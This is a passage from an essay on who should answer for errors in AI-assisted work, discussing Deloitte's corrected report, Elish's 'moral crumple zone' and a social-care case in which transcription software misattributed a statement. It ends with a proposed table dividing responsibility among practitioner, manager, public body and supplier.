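Deloitte also changed its disclaimer. In June, it warned that it had not independently verified information from the department unless it stated otherwise. In September, it extended the warning to academic and other literature. A firm can reasonably say that it has not repeated a scholar's research, but it should at least check that the scholar wrote the book it cites.

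The reissued final report disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model from OpenAI. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000, and press reports put the refund at slightly under A$98,000. The first eight pages of the statement contain 16 footnotes, which someone could have checked in 80 minutes at five minutes each.

This correction was better than many, because readers can compare the dated versions and a note gives the reason for the second. But the note mentions citation errors without listing them or their causes, so anyone who quoted the June version has to compare the documents line by line.

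### Does sign-off put the blame on the wrong person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

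One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators believed a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was stuck open. People blamed the operators for misreading the situation, but the designers had given them a misleading panel.

The same thing could easily happen with sign-off. A temporary worker at HMRC who suspended a mother's child benefit had no PAYE check because people at a workshop months earlier had removed it. Punishing that worker for failing to notice that the mother had a job would have protected the people who designed the process. Green similarly criticises requirements for human oversight because they can move responsibility away from the leaders who chose the software and the companies that sold it.

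Defenders of sign-off reply that a named person must still answer for the record. Joan needs to be able to ask why her file mentions suicide and get an answer from someone who knows her. The supplier can't tell her, and a council complaints team knows only what is in the file. The social worker was the only professional in the room. If the rules excused him from responsibility for errors in the draft, he would have less reason to listen to the recording, and Joan would lose a safeguard that nobody else could provide.

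A social worker who is not answerable for her own assessment also has a weaker claim to disagree with her employer about it. Councils might then ask her to accept a standard summary, as Australia's aged-care assessors have to accept the level an algorithm gives.

Each argument is right about a different demand on the practitioner. An authority can always expect the person who signed to explain what they did and help correct the mistake. It should punish them only if they had the evidence, time, training and power to do better. Elish's objection applies mainly to punishment, and Joan needs an answer whether or not anyone is punished.

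### A fairer division of responsibility

A division of responsibility that meets both concerns would make each party answer for what it controls and keep evidence of what it did.

| Who | What they should answer for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioner | Checking important facts against the sources available, writing their own judgement, reporting errors | Passages opened, corrections made, reasons |
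| Manager | Providing enough time and training, and accepting a refusal to sign | Caseloads, review times, training records |
| Public body | Choosing a lawful and tested system, measuring detection rates, correcting errors, paying compensation | Legal advice, test results, correction log |
| Supplier | Disclosing known faults and software changes, preserving drafts and logs, helping to trace errors | Test results, version history, contract |

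For sign-off to work, a practitioner must be able to refuse to sign without a penalty. The system needs an "unchecked" status for notes that nobody has had time to review, and the manager has to deal with the backlog. Otherwise, practitioners will sometimes sign notes they haven't checked because they have run out of time.

The harmed person should not have to work out which of the four was at fault. The public body should first correct the error and compensate the person, then recover money from the supplier if the contract allows it. The public body should therefore negotiate that right before it buys the tool, and also access to the logs it would need to prove its case.

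In Joan's case, the saved draft shows that the software produced the false sentence by confusing the two speakers, and the time stamps show that the social worker approved the note after two minutes without opening the recording. If his manager had allowed 20 minutes and trained him to check statements about self-harm, he should have to explain why he did not check this one. If he had 12 notes to finish that afternoon and had already told his manager that he could not check them, the manager and the council should answer for the missed error. If the supplier knew that its tool often confused mothers with daughters and had not told the council, the council should ask the supplier to pay part of the compensation and to warn every other authority that uses the tool.
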